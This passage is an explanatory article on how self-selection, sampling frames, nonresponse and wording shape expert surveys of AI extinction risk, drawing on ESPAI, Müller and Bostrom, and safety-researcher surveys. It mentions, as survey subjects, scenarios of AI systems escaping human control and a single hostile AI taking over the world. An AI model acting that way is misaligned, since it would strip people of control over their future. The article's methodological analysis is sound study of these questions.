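# Self-selection and perception in expert surveys about future technology risk

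## What an expert survey about future risk can measure

An expert survey is a questionnaire for people who know a subject well. In surveys about a technology still in development, respondents usually give forecasts, such as when a machine will manage some task, how likely an accident is, or how much good or harm will follow. Researchers have surveyed experts about nuclear waste, chemicals and nanotechnology, and since at least 2009 about artificial intelligence. The research project AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts calls it the largest and longest-running survey of its kind.

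People cite surveys of AI researchers to support two different claims. The first is that a certain share of researchers think advanced AI could end very badly. The second is that the chance of this happening is, say, 5% or 16%. A well-run survey can establish the first claim and still be weak evidence for the second. For example, an accurate poll of geologists in 1925 would have shown that most of them rejected continental drift, even though the continents do move.

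The people who run ESPAI accept this. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 wave, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) consider AI researchers well placed to make educated guesses, but note that they are experts in AI research, not forecasting. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it is still worth establishing what researchers believe. Commentators have often said that nobody who works in AI worries about an existential catastrophe, which would be reassuring if it were true. A survey can show that this is false without showing that the worried researchers are right.

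Even the first claim holds only if the published number accurately reflects the researchers' views, and the survey process can misrepresent those views at several points.

### From the population to the published figure

The 2023 wave of ESPAI is a good worked example because it has a detailed published check on the people who did not reply. AI Impacts ran a later wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

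A survey's target population is the whole group whose views it is meant to describe, in this case AI researchers. No register of AI researchers exists, so the organisers have to build a sampling frame, the list from which they draw the people they invite. AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at five large AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, about 21,800 people. Such a list omits an expert engineer whose employer keeps her work secret but includes a student with one co-authored paper. Coverage error occurs when the frame leaves out part of the target population or includes people from outside it.

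Self-selection also occurs before a survey's list of experts is drawn up, because people choose to become AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That optimism is part of the answer when a survey is used to describe what AI researchers think, but it is a possible source of error when the survey is used to support claims about the technology.

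More people drop out before anyone has read a word. AI Impacts found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of the authors, or 92%. Of these addresses 1,607 failed, which left 18,459 that worked, so roughly 3,300 of the named authors never had the chance to answer. The loss does no harm if having a findable address is unrelated to one's views about AI. (Many surveys invite only a random sample of their frame, and this adds sampling error, the luck of the draw. ESPAI did so in 2022, when it wrote to a random half of the authors, but in 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach.)

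The second form of self-selection occurs when people decide whether to accept an invitation. If the invitation names the survey's subject, their opinions on that subject can influence the decision. Self-selection is even stronger in an audience that chose to attend an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that asked such an audience almost the same extinction question as ESPAI 2023. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in the earlier survey. Self-selection does not account for the whole gap, because the audience also came from a different population, chose from ranges instead of typing a number, read a slightly altered question, and answered more than two years later. Still, a gap of 34 percentage points is a good reason to check who took part in a survey before quoting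 it.

Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 3,270 opened the ESPAI questionnaire and 2,778 answered at least one question. The response rate, which is the share of people successfully contacted who answer, was therefore 15%. The missing answers from the other 15,681 people could cause nonresponse bias, the difference between the respondents' result and the result if everyone invited had answered. The response rate does not measure this bias. At a rate of 15% the bias could be large, but there is none if the people who reply think like the people who don't.

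Item nonresponse, where a respondent skips a single question, is a smaller problem here. Grace and colleagues found that on average 96% of those who saw an opinion question answered it, and 95% of respondents finished the survey. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts sent most questions to only a random fraction of respondents. When a question has 655 answers, the other 2,000 or so respondents mostly never saw it, but critics have mistaken such low totals for refusals.

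Asking the question can introduce measurement error, a difference between what respondents think and what they write down. Respondents may misread the question, make up a number because they have no settled view, or react to some detail of the wording. Survey researchers call it a framing effect when answers change because of a change in wording or format that should not matter.

The last step is turning the raw answers into published results. ESPAI's best-known graph shows the probability of human-level AI rising year by year, but each respondent gave only three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst has to fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions, and that both steps call for judgement. For example, Grace and colleagues entered "never" as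 100 million years, and report that the exact ceiling made no difference to their analysis. The extinction answers need much less processing because each is a single percentage. The analysts discarded two that fell outside the range from 0 to 100.

A correct number can also be described wrongly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs another panel of AI experts, called LEAP. It asked the members to predict what share of the panel would eventually say that a scenario of rapid AI progress had come closest to the truth. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of the scenario. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the institute later changed the text to match the question.

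### What a larger sample can and cannot do

Two kinds of error are mixed together in any survey average. Random error comes from chance: another draw of respondents would have given a slightly different figure. Bias is an error that points the same way in every draw. If *s* is the standard deviation of individual answers and *n* the number of answers, then for independent draws from the people willing to reply

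expected squared error = bias² + *s*²/*n*

and *n* appears only in the second term.

ESPAI's sampling error shrank as the survey grew between waves. In 2022, 559 people answered its question about the long-run impact of advanced AI, and in 2023, 2,704 did. Under the standard formula, the 95% margin of error around a share of 38% is about 4 percentage points with 559 answers and a little under 2 points with 2,704.

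Suppose half of a field of 20,000 researchers is worried about some risk, and all of them are invited to a survey. If 20% of the worried researchers and 10% of the rest reply, 2,000 worried and 1,000 unworried people answer, so 67% of respondents are worried. In a field ten times larger with the same response rates, 20,000 worried and 10,000 unworried people answer. The result is again 67%, but the margin of error falls from nearly two percentage points to about half a point. The true figure is 50% in both cases, so the larger survey is just as biased, though its smaller margin makes it look more trustworthy.

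A confidence band shows how precisely a survey has estimated the average opinion, and individual opinions may be far from that average even when the band is narrow. The band around ESPAI's forecast for human-level AI was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues caution that this reflects the larger sample rather than greater agreement among researchers.

### The extinction questions and their answers

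The 2023 survey covered extinction in two ways. For the first question, which went to everyone, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of the respondents, 57.8% gave this outcome at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The median was 5% and the mean 9%.

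For the second approach, AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three more direct questions. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), all three began "What probability do you put on", named a cause, and continued "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named or in whether they ended with a time limit.

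| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The paper once describes the last column as the share who gave "greater than 10%", but the wording in its abstract is "at least". The abstract is correct, because the second group's median was not above 10%, as it would have been if 51% of that group had given more than 10%.

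The second row is odd because the people who received the second question gave higher probabilities than those who received the first. Losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances might cause a catastrophe, so anyone reasoning consistently would give the second question a probability no higher than the first. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, which leaves the wording or chance to explain the difference.

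All three questions combine extinction with "disempowerment", because the organisers wanted to cover any outcome in which humanity loses control of its future. Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that, as a result, nobody knows how much of a respondent's 5% refers to extinction. She suspects from written comments that the share may be low. A headline about "a 5% risk of extinction" therefore leaves out disempowerment.

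The table also shows why it matters which average a headline uses. The median of the 1,321 answers in the first row is 5%, the 661st answer when they are sorted by size. The mean, their sum divided by 1,321, is 16.2%. Five invented respondents who answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% have the same median and mean. If the most worried of them answers 95% instead of 55%, the mean rises to 24.2% and the median stays at 5%.

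The median describes the person in the middle, so a minority with very high numbers cannot pull it up. It can also miss real changes. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. A small change in answers can also move the median a lot. In the first group, 47% had already answered 10% or more, so the median would have doubled if another 4% of respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%. Medians also don't necessarily sum to the same total as individual answers. The medians for the five impacts of HLMI sum to 75%, although each respondent's answers had to total 100%. The means do sum to 100%. It is best to report both the median and the mean, along with the share of respondents above some threshold.

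### No outcome to check against

None of these summaries measures how large the risk is. If a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days and it rains on 70 of them, we can tell that the forecasts were too low. We can't check an extinction forecast this way because it concerns a single event that has never happened. Portfolio makes the same point about the later ESPAI figures, which are expert estimates and not probabilities calculated from measured frequencies.

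Waiting won't do much to show which answers were right either. Two of the three questions set no date, so no length of survival would prove an answer too high. The third covers the period to 2123. If one respondent gave 5% and another 0.01%, and humanity is still alive and in control at the end of that period, that outcome was 95% likely under the first forecast and 99.99% likely under the second. The evidence would therefore favour the second by a factor of only 1.05. If the catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to check the forecasts.

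Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is more critical of such estimates. She argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be open to proof or disproof. Her objection applies to anyone who presents a survey median as a measurement of the risk, but not to a claim about what researchers believe, since another survey of the same people could contradict it.

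Only indirect evidence about the forecasters remains, and for ESPAI it is mixed. Grace and colleagues point out that subject-matter experts have often forecast poorly, and that their own respondents disagree so widely that few of them can be close to the truth. They add that the average of many poor guesses has sometimes been fairly accurate. Averaging works when the errors fall on both sides of the truth and cancel. If a whole field shares a mistaken assumption, averaging more answers does not reduce the error it causes.

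ESPAI includes some forecasts that can be checked against events. In 2023 its respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and to fine-tune a language model without further human help. A good record on such questions would be a reason to trust AI researchers about what software will do in the next few years, but a much weaker reason to trust them about extinction, which also depends on what governments, companies and armies do with the software.

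## Deciding who counts as an expert

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that, among those who answered a question about intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial. It would help to know what "close to" meant, since a wider or narrower group might have answered differently.

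Nobody needs a licence to be an AI expert, so anyone planning a survey has to choose a rule for who goes on the list. ESPAI's rule in 2023 was a paper published the year before at one of six venues. Whatever the rule, some members of the target population will be missing. The coverage error this causes depends on how many they are and how much their views differ:

coverage error = share missing × (average answer on the list − average answer among the missing)

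If a list misses 10% of the population and the missing people would answer 20 percentage points higher than the rest, the result is 2 points too low.

### Five common sampling frames

| Who is on the list | Who is missing | Likely effect on the reported risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who recently published at chosen venues | People who publish elsewhere or not at all, including many specialists in law, security and social effects | Hard to predict |
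| The most-cited researchers | Younger people and those in new subfields | Towards the opinions of an older generation |
| People who attended a meeting | Anyone who thought the topic wasn't worth the trip | Towards whatever belief drew people to the meeting |
| Members of a specialist community | People who looked at the subject, were unconvinced and did something else | Up in a community formed around a danger, down in one formed around a product |
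| A panel picked by the organisers | People the organisers don't know or don't rate | Towards the organisers' own opinions |

Polls taken at different meetings can produce very different results, even within a few years. In 2006, many prominent AI researchers gathered at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, and 123 of those present voted on the earliest that machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Three years later, 21 people answered a similar poll at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad, human-like abilities. They gave even odds that a machine would do Nobel Prize-level research by 2045, 36 years away. Müller and Bostrom collected both results. The questions differed, but the wording and three years of progress are unlikely to explain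 the whole difference. Self-selection probably contributed, since people who expect AGI within their lifetimes are much more likely to attend a conference about it.

### The same questions put to four groups

Differences in wording make separate polls hard to compare. Müller and Bostrom avoided this problem in 2012 and 2013 by sending one questionnaire to four groups. They defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a lower bar than ESPAI's. Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI. They also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI. This question was much like ESPAI's, but its worst outcome was worded "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

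| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for 50% chance of HLMI | Mean for "extremely good" | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 28% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 31% | 6% |
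| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 20% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 24% | 18% |

The AGI attendees gave an existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" groups (the conference attendees) and "technical" ones. The blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives a similar summary, in which philosophers of AI and people in other speculative fields say about 20% and ordinary technical researchers say about 7%. This distinction doesn't fit the AGI group, because Müller and Bostrom also report that the vast majority of its members do technical work.

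A better explanation is that the AGI attendees came because they took very powerful AI seriously. They gave the two extreme outcomes a combined probability of 52%, compared with 28% among the most-cited authors. Selecting people who expect AI to be powerful can therefore raise both the hopes and the fears in a survey, so classifying a sample as optimistic or pessimistic is too simple. This explanation fits the philosophy conference less well. Its attendees were often critical of claims about easy progress in AI, yet they gave catastrophe a high probability. This may be because they were instructed to assume that HLMI will exist, which made their doubts about progress irrelevant.

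The bottom row of the table is what people usually quote, and it owes a lot to the AGI conferences. Their attendees received 20% of the invitations but supplied 42% of the replies, and the overall median of 2040 is the same as theirs. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted these meetings, as well as the philosophy conference, and they think this familiarity shows in the response rates. (They also pressed 28 people who had not replied, and got three more answers.)

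The survey's headline result was a 31% chance that the outcome would be "bad" or "extremely bad". Weighting each group by the number of people invited would give about 25%. Both figures combine the opinions of three conferences, a Greek professional body and 100 famous authors, which together are not a population anyone would want to know about. The separate results for each group are more useful, although they rest on few people. In a group of 29, one person answering 100% instead of 0% raises the mean by more than 3 percentage points.

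### Selection into a field

Even if every AI researcher answered a survey, the results would depend on who had chosen to enter the field. Philosophy has a well-documented example of how strong this kind of selection might be.

In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers, in *What do philosophers believe?*, surveyed faculty at 99 philosophy departments and received 931 responses, a rate of 47%. Of the respondents, 14.6% accepted or leaned towards theism and 72.8% towards atheism. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, however, the split was 72.3% theism, 19.1% atheism and 8.5% other answers, according to Feser (2009) in *trust experts*. These percentages are consistent with Bourget and Chalmers' count of 47 such specialists, and correspond to 34, 9 and 4 people.

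By the same numbers, a theist was about 19 times as likely as an atheist to list religion as a specialism. About 136 respondents were theists, and 34 of them (25%) listed it. Of the roughly 678 atheists, 9 did (1.3%).

There are two obvious explanations for why specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God more often than other philosophers do. Studying the arguments for God may persuade people, in which case the specialists' opinion is evidence that the arguments are good. Or believers may find the subject more interesting than atheists do, in which case they held their opinion before they became experts. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. Bourget and Chalmers conclude only that specialist opinion exists in philosophy, "whether or not specialists are more likely to be right".

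Religion is an extreme case, however. Excluding "other" answers, 79% of the specialists were theists, compared with 13% of everyone else, a gap of 66 percentage points. The average gap between specialists and non-specialists across all the survey's questions was about 9 points. Even if selection is strong here, it may be weaker in other fields.

The choice of departments also affected the results. The 2009 list came mainly from a ranking of philosophy departments. The organisers repeated the survey in 2020 with a much broader list of 7,685 philosophers, and 18.9% of respondents were theists. The share was smaller in the departments comparable to those of 2009. A list based on prestige can give a different answer from one that covers a whole profession, even when neither was designed with the question in mind.

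In AI, self-selection could work in both directions. People who fear the technology have a reason to take up safety research, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm, while people who expect great benefits have a reason to help build it. Those who think AI is overrated may go into another field. Two groups could therefore disagree about the risk even if neither knows anything the other doesn't.

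### Two surveys of safety researchers

Two surveys published in 2021 invited only people who work on the long-term risks of AI. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with such risks, ran one of them in May. He invited about 117 people from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, three other organisations and a group who had recently left OpenAI, and 44 (38%) replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean 40%. Each is at least twice the corresponding figure for ESPAI's 2023 question on losing control of AI, though that question covered a narrower range of outcomes.

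Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a longer questionnaire to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied (56%). Respondents gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. It is surprising that these estimates were lower than those in Bensinger's survey, because the question included war and deliberate misuse, which Bensinger's left out. If anything, including them should have raised the estimates.

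Four organisations appeared on both lists, but the mix of respondents was different. Of those who named an employer, 5 out of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 out of 43 in the other. The MIRI respondents' mean was 80%. Without them and the 17 people who named no employer, Bensinger's mean falls from 40% to 28%, but his median falls only from 30% to 26%. The number of MIRI staff may explain much of the difference in means, but it doesn't explain the difference in medians. The answer format may have contributed, since Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a menu with fourteen options below 10%, whereas Bensinger let people type a number.

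Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied, and that some respondents knew he considered the risk high, which could have influenced their answers. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote that they would do many things differently a second time, and advised readers to treat their results as one piece of evidence among many. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* notes that the population surveyed had changed from AI experts in general to people already working on safety and governance. Presenting either result as the opinion of "AI researchers" would therefore be misleading.

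A specialist sample is still useful for questions that most AI researchers have never considered. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked which of five kinds of catastrophe was most likely, supposing that one happened. Respondents disagreed widely, so joining a field because of a shared worry evidently does not make people agree on what will go wrong. Every scenario got a probability of 70% or more from at least one respondent, but 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios.

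There is also some evidence that opinions change after people join the field. One of the five scenarios was the classic one, in which a single hostile AI quickly takes over the world, and 69% of respondents said they now considered it less likely than they did in their first year in the field. They were relying on memory, and some may only have come to think that another catastrophe would happen first. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety researchers simply keep the beliefs they arrived with.

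### A panel with four entrances

Organisers often combine several kinds of sampling frame. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which the same panel answers several rounds of questions and sees a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. They defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of "identifying, assessing, or addressing harms associated with artificial intelligence". Candidates needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, safety organisation or government agency, or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk.

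This definition makes sense for a study that compares 24 types of risk, but it is not neutral, because people who think AI will do little harm have less reason to spend years studying it.

The researchers recruited panellists by writing to experts in a database they had compiled, asking participants to nominate colleagues, putting a self-nomination form online, and approaching professional networks. They could count invitations only for the database and the nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. About 109 of the 272 panellists (40%) therefore seem to have come through the form or the networks. Nobody knows how many people saw those appeals, so the response rate for the whole panel can't be calculated. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves may be more concerned about AI than other experts. Nominations by colleagues carry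 a similar risk, as people tend to know others who share their interests.

Panellists also selected themselves for individual risks. They rated a risk's probability and severity only if they claimed expertise in it, which left between 34 and 163 raters per risk. Saeri and colleagues note that people may be especially worried about their own area, though this did not hold for every risk. For example, overreliance on AI ranked 8th of the 24 risks when all panellists chose their three greatest concerns, but 20th in the severity ratings, which came only from people who claimed expertise in the risk they were rating.

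The study ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds. The loss of the other 58 matters more than it would in an ordinary survey, because a Delphi study is meant to bring opinions closer together. Participants in a small minority may change their minds, or they may lose interest and leave. If dissenters leave more often than others, agreement will grow from round to round even if nobody is persuaded. Comparing the first-round answers of those who left with those of the people who stayed would test for this.

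The panel's average forecast gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no further precautions are taken. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These are the beliefs of a group of people engaged with AI's harms, and it would be wrong to attribute them to AI experts in general.

### Researchers at the leading companies

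ESPAI's publication rule avoids this sort of recruitment, but it misses researchers whose employers keep their work secret. The problem is most serious for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because these companies have commercial and security reasons for secrecy.

It is hard to say which way their absence shifts the result. They may have worked with unreleased systems and so expect faster progress. Many have a financial interest in their employer's success, which might make them play down the danger, but others may have joined because they were worried and wanted to influence how the company behaves. In Bensinger's survey, the respondents from OpenAI gave a mean of 21%, well below the overall 40%, but this is weak evidence because they were a handful of people who worked on long-term risk and may not have been typical of the company's engineers.

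The size of the problem depends on which group the claim is about. Suppose that 5% of all AI researchers work at these companies, that none of them are on the list, and that their average answer would differ from everyone else's by 20 points. The coverage error would be only 1 point, which hardly matters for a claim about all AI researchers. But if someone cites the survey for the views of people building the most advanced systems, the list could be missing most of those people. The best remedy would be to survey a separate sample of company staff and report the two sets of results separately.

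### Knowing a technology and knowing its risks

The kind of expertise a survey needs depends on its questions. An engineer who designs car engines could tell us whether a cleaner engine is possible, but may not know how many people die from exhaust fumes. To find out how many lives the cleaner engine would save, we would ask an epidemiologist, even one who can't repair a car.

A question about human extinction from AI combines several questions that call for different expertise. Machine-learning researchers are well placed to judge whether high-level machine intelligence can be built with known methods. Safety researchers work more closely on whether such a system would pursue goals its makers did not intend. People who study security and politics may know more than either group about whether it could obtain weapons or money and how governments would respond. A sample drawn from the author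 lists of machine-learning conferences therefore includes many experts on the first question but few on the last two.

Asking respondents to rate their own expertise isn't enough to decide who counts as an expert. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents rated themselves from 0 to 9. The average was 6.3 for technical work in AI and 5.9 for the survey's questions, which included AI's long-run impact on humanity. Although 107 of the 170 respondents were computer scientists, the group rated itself almost as expert on these questions as on technical work.

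Risk specialists have usually thought more about what could go wrong, but they are also more likely to have entered their field because they were worried. Saeri and colleagues accepted this drawback, and the possibility that forecasters would have given better-calibrated probabilities, because rating 24 different risks requires detailed knowledge. If the budget allows, it is better to ask builders and risk specialists the same questions and publish both sets of answers side by side. The choice of expert matters less if the two groups agree, but if they disagree, an average of their answers would mainly reflect how many people the organisers invited from each group.

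### Questions to ask of a sampling frame

- Which group does the headline describe, and is it the group on the list? "AI experts" can mean conference authors, safety researchers or people who filled in an online form.
- What did people have to do to get on the list? Would someone who considers the risk negligible have done it?
- Is there a complete list at all? If people could nominate themselves, nobody can calculate a response rate.
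- Who is known to be missing, and how large is that group compared with the population in the claim?
- Do the organisers know the people they invited, or have a public position on the subject?
- If the sample combines several groups, are their results available separately, and how many people are in each?
- Does the question call for knowledge of how the technology works, of how it could cause harm, or of how governments and companies would react?

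## Inviting experts without attracting only the interested

In October 2023, three AI researchers received the same survey invitation from AI Impacts. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored it because she generally doesn't answer e-mails from strangers asking her to do extra work. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. All three gave their reasons in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

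Mitchell and Dietterich lowered the response rate by the same amount, but Dietterich's refusal is more worrying because it came from his opinion of the survey's subject. Ignored e-mails could still skew the result. Mitchell suspects that junior people are more likely to reply, because they get less e-mail or are more eager to be heard.

### Why people agree to answer

Survey researchers often explain people's decisions about whether to take part with leverage-saliency theory, which Groves, Singer and Corning set out in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (2000). A request has several features that might matter to the recipient, such as the topic, the sponsor, the payment and the effort involved. Leverage is how strongly a feature inclines a particular person for or against taking part. Salience is how prominent the feature is in the request. If an invitation doesn't reveal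 the topic, the topic can't affect the decision, however much the person would have cared about it.

*Toward a benefit cost theory of survey participation* similarly holds that people take part when they judge that the benefits outweigh the costs. Suppose Anna often thinks about where AI is heading and Ben rarely does. The topic is worth 3 points to Anna and nothing to Ben, a $50 reward is worth 1 point to her and 3 to him, and the effort subtracts 2 points for each. An unpaid survey that advertises its topic attracts Anna (3 − 2 = 1) but not Ben (0 − 2 = −2), while a paid survey that hides its topic attracts Ben (3 − 2 = 1) but not Anna (1 − 2 = −1). If the invitation mentions both the topic and the money, both reply.

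When an invitation hides the survey's topic, people still decide whether to take part based on what it does mention. Hiding the topic helps only if those details are less related to their opinions about AI than the topic is.

In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004) derived three hypotheses from the theory: people are more likely to agree to a survey on a subject that interests them, paying them narrows the gap in participation between the interested and the rest, and the effect of interest on participation can bias the results. The second hypothesis is the useful one for an organiser, because it gives a reason to pay people beyond getting more replies.

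Whether payment reduces bias depends on which researchers it persuades to respond. In the invented field described earlier, half the researchers are worried, and they reply twice as often as the rest. The first row of the table shows that survey without payment, and the other rows show three ways a payment could double its response rate.

| Effect of the payment | Worried researchers who reply | Other researchers who reply | Response rate | Worried share of respondents |
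|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 20% | 10% | 15% | 67% |
| Doubles both rates | 40% | 20% | 30% | 67% |
| Adds 15 points to both rates | 35% | 25% | 30% | 58% |
| Attracts mostly the unworried | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% |

The true share is 50%, so the payment removes the bias only in the last row. In the second row, it doubles the number of replies but does not improve the estimate.

### How AI Impacts invited people

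AI Impacts tried to make the topic less noticeable and to give people other reasons to reply. In 2023 it e-mailed each author individually with a private link to the questionnaire. The e-mails described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts did not want people to decide whether to reply based on their opinions about AI's dangers.

AI Impacts also tested payment in a randomised pilot. It offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to about 1,000 people (5% of the addresses it had collected) and invited another 5% with no reward. Grace and colleagues report "substantially higher" response rates in the paid group, without giving the two figures. AI Impacts then offered the reward to everyone, including the unpaid group. It had invited the pilot groups on 11 October and everyone else on 15 October, so the comparison probably lasted only about four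 days.

The $50 reward was generous, at nearly $190 an hour based on the organisers' estimate that the survey took a median of 16 minutes. It was probably a weaker incentive in some countries, because the invitation warned that people there could only choose a donation.

The pilot is good evidence that money increased the response rate, but it doesn't show which row of the table ESPAI was in. To find out, AI Impacts would have to compare the paid and unpaid groups' answers about risk, and the groups were too small for a precise comparison. If 120 paid and 60 unpaid people had replied, for example, the margin of error on the difference in the share who were worried would have been about 15 percentage points.

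Before sending the invitations, AI Impacts sent everyone an announcement that invited questions, and the team discussed concerns with researchers who replied. For people like Mitchell, an earlier message may make the sender a little more familiar.

AI Impacts then sent at least four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace reports that different versions of the 2022 invitation had response rates of 8% to 9%, which rose to about 17% after several reminders. Some of the late replies would have come anyway, but reminders give forgetful and busy people another chance to respond. Most people in the 2023 survey had only nine days between the invitation and the deadline, so someone on a two-week holiday could have missed every message.

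### What still gave the topic away

A determined recipient could easily find out more, because the e-mails gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier ESPAI surveys. Some researchers had taken part before, and others had probably seen the results in the news. Grace says the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed scientific paper in the world in 2017. Dietterich told Scientific American that the questions had the same slant "as in previous years", so he probably knew what to expect despite the vague description.

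Grace doubts that many people worked out that the survey would ask about extinction. She points out that the abstract of the 2016 paper covers only the timing of AI progress, and that the page on the 2022 survey doesn't mention extinction until some way down. In the 2024 wave, only four respondents mentioned her by name in written comments. This count is weak evidence, because anyone who recognised her name and deleted the e-mail left no comment.

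Her comparison with 2016 is more persuasive. AI Impacts was almost unknown then, yet the response rate was slightly higher than in 2023 and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same 5%. If recognition of the organisers were driving the result, the median should have risen as they became better known. Both surveys could still be biased, for instance if people who are curious about the future of AI are also more worried about it.

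In 2022, Grace also varied the sponsors' names and logos on the invitations. She tried different combinations, including Oxford, AI Impacts and the safety non-profit MIRI, and sent some invitations with no logo. The response rates were similar, and the small differences looked like noise. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she sent small batches one after another and changed other parts of the e-mail as she went.

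Even a careful comparison of response rates under different logos could miss self-selection. A MIRI logo might attract ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics, leaving the response rate unchanged but the respondents more worried as a group. To test for this, an organiser has to compare the answers collected under each logo as well as the response rates.

There is some reason to expect this pattern. AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and regards AI as a threat to humanity's existence. This gives the movement's critics a reason to ignore the survey. Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, and a few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. Both tendencies would raise the reported risk.

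### Refusals on grounds of opinion

Dietterich objected that many questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. For some, respondents had to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher believes. He thought that almost any answers to those questions could be used to support alarming conclusions. A vaguer invitation could not have prevented his refusal, because he decided after reading the questions.

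Van Erven similarly complains that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and he worries that such talk distracts from more urgent problems. But he took part, so disapproval of the survey doesn't always keep people out of it.

AI Impacts replies that people do decline because of their opinions, but probably not many. Grace knows of a few cases, and in 2024 she added a link for people to explain why they didn't want to take part. Of the tens of thousands she had invited, 12 used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. The concerns included that it would help campaigns to slow AI down and that long-term risks would take attention away from "systemic problems". Grace says this could mean that about 10% of non-respondents refused because of their opinions, but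 she thinks that is unlikely and that the effect would be small anyway.

She may be right, but this poll is far too small to support the estimate. Even if the 12 people were a random sample of non-respondents, a result of two would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 48%. They were not a random sample either, because people with a grievance have more reason to click on a link and explain it. On the other hand, as Grace notes, people who say they lacked time might have found it if they had been more worried about AI.

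### How much to tell people beforehand

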